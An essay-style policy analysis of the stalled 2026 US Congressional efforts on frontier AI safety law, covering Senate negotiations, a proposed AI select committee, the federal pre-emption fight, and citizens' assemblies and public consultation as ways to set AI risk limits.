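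By the end of the month, the Senate talks had stopped. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, still had not agreed on a text. Cruz said the committee could now take up a bill only after the election, in the last weeks of the old Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). By early December, Congress had passed no frontier safety law.

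The calendar partly explains the delay, but the incentives also favoured it. A Republican who pushed a bill risked a quarrel with the president just before an election. A Democrat who expected to win could hope for a stronger bill in 2027, and many were already describing AI as a task for the next Congress. Each could sincerely want a law and still prefer not to pass one in September. The public bore the risk of the delay, since the labs kept testing new models in the meantime.

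Democrats could win Congress and still be unable to pass a frontier AI law on their own. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Hickenlooper expects his party to hold at most 56 of the 100 Senate seats, so it would need at least four Republican senators to pass most bills and 11 to override a veto by Trump, who is president until January 2029. A frontier AI law in the next two years will therefore probably need either Trump's signature or an incident alarming enough to turn many Republicans against him.

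The new majorities can do some things alone, including issuing subpoenas from 3 January. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations that members have promised. These cover AI companies, Nvidia, data centres, surveillance, Elon Musk's businesses and the industry's ties to the White House. With so many subjects, legislators could easily spend 2027 on the ones that embarrass the president and neglect how labs test their models.

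### The quarrel over a Senate committee

In his letter of 19 November, Hickenlooper asked the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, to consider a select committee on AI. He also wants a plan for regulation ready on the new leader's first day, including support for outside evaluators, and he would consider banning AI systems that improve themselves. Senator Ruben Gallego had proposed a similar committee in September, and Ted Lieu had suggested one to House leaders.

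The argument for a select committee is mostly about expertise. AI falls under several committees, and few of their members can study it closely. One senior House Democrat told Solender that it "would be a waste" to have staff learn a great deal about AI when a select committee could do the work. Congress used to get expert advice on technology from its Office of Technology Assessment, which it closed in 1995.

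Some members object that a new committee would take work from existing ones. They are protecting their own influence, but a new committee could also slow legislation, because committees that share a subject can spend months arguing over who handles a bill. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats are still debating the best way to set rules quickly.

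The committee's usefulness would depend largely on its powers. The Senate's Select Committee on Intelligence can send bills to the full Senate. The House committee on the climate crisis, which Democrats created in 2019, could only hold hearings and make recommendations. A committee with only those powers would make Congress better informed but would not help it act faster. Its members would also become obvious targets for donors. White thinks cryptocurrency groups spent $13.5 million to help Pete Ricketts in Nebraska because he sits on the Banking Committee.

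### The fight over pre-emption

The main obstacle to a bargain in Congress has been pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year bar on state AI rules from a budget bill. Republicans tried again to pre-empt state rules that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but failed again.

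In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept such laws. The order could not itself repeal state laws, since only Congress or a valid federal rule can displace them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal attempt to override these laws since then, and argues that no president or agency can erase them (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). Six months after the order, states were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

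The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 offered national safety duties in return for its three-year bar, which covered only state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general enforce the new national standards. Roll Call reported that the draft would also displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

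Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft would turn the states' minimum into a maximum. His group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but argued that a national law should protect people at least as much as the laws it replaces.

Suppose Congress gave labs 15 days to report an incident. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline if the federal law set a minimum standard, but not if it set a maximum. Because labs tend to plan around the strictest state rule, a federal maximum could reduce protection across the whole country, even though it would give most states their first frontier AI law.

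The SAFE AI Act outline instead makes the federal law a minimum that states can exceed. Labs would still face some differences between states, though these are small at present. A minimum gives some protection against regulatory capture, since an industry that weakened the federal rule would still have to persuade each state. It is politically weak because pre-emption is what many Republicans, and Leading the Future's donors, most want from a bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes Trump as opposed to regulation, so he would have little reason to sign a law that leaves states free to add their own rules.

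### Asking the public directly

Officials and labs can also ask people what they want without waiting for an election. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be broadly representative, to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own.

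Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's version. In 2024 it also added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. So the consultation changed a real product, but only slightly. Anthropic had chosen the question, which was how a chatbot should behave, and was free to ignore the answers. Participants had no say in how long Anthropic should test a model or whether it should release one.

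Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose a small group of people by lottery, as courts do with jurors, and the members hear from experts before they make recommendations. This addresses several weaknesses of elections, because members have weeks to study one subject, need no campaign money and never face re-election. But whoever picks the experts can influence the outcome.

The influence of a citizens' assembly depends mostly on what officials are required to do with its advice. In 2017, an assembly of 99 Irish citizens recommended much wider access to abortion. The government held a referendum the next year, and 66% of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the climate proposals of 150 citizens unfiltered, then dropped or weakened many of them. In Belgium, 60 randomly chosen people met over three weekends in early 2024 to discuss AI.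 Negotiators had already settled the main terms of the EU's AI Act, Europe's most important AI law, in December 2023, so the panel came too late to change them.

Public seats on a board or agency last longer than an assembly, but the method of appointment can defeat their purpose. Each of America's twelve regional Federal Reserve Banks has nine directors, six of whom are supposed to represent the public, but the banks in the region elect three of those six. If labs could choose the public's representatives, they would probably choose agreeable ones. It would be safer to have a legislature appoint them or to draw them by lottery. A single public director could not outvote the others, but could read documents that outsiders never see and ask why a test had gone ahead.

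These methods suit questions that allow time for deliberation, especially how much risk a lab may impose on people who never agreed to it. None of them would have helped on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff had to decide within hours whether to stop a test. Technical experts have no special authority to set that limit on risk, and legislators have a reason to avoid the question. Congress could have an assembly consider it every two years and require the regulator to adopt each recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing.
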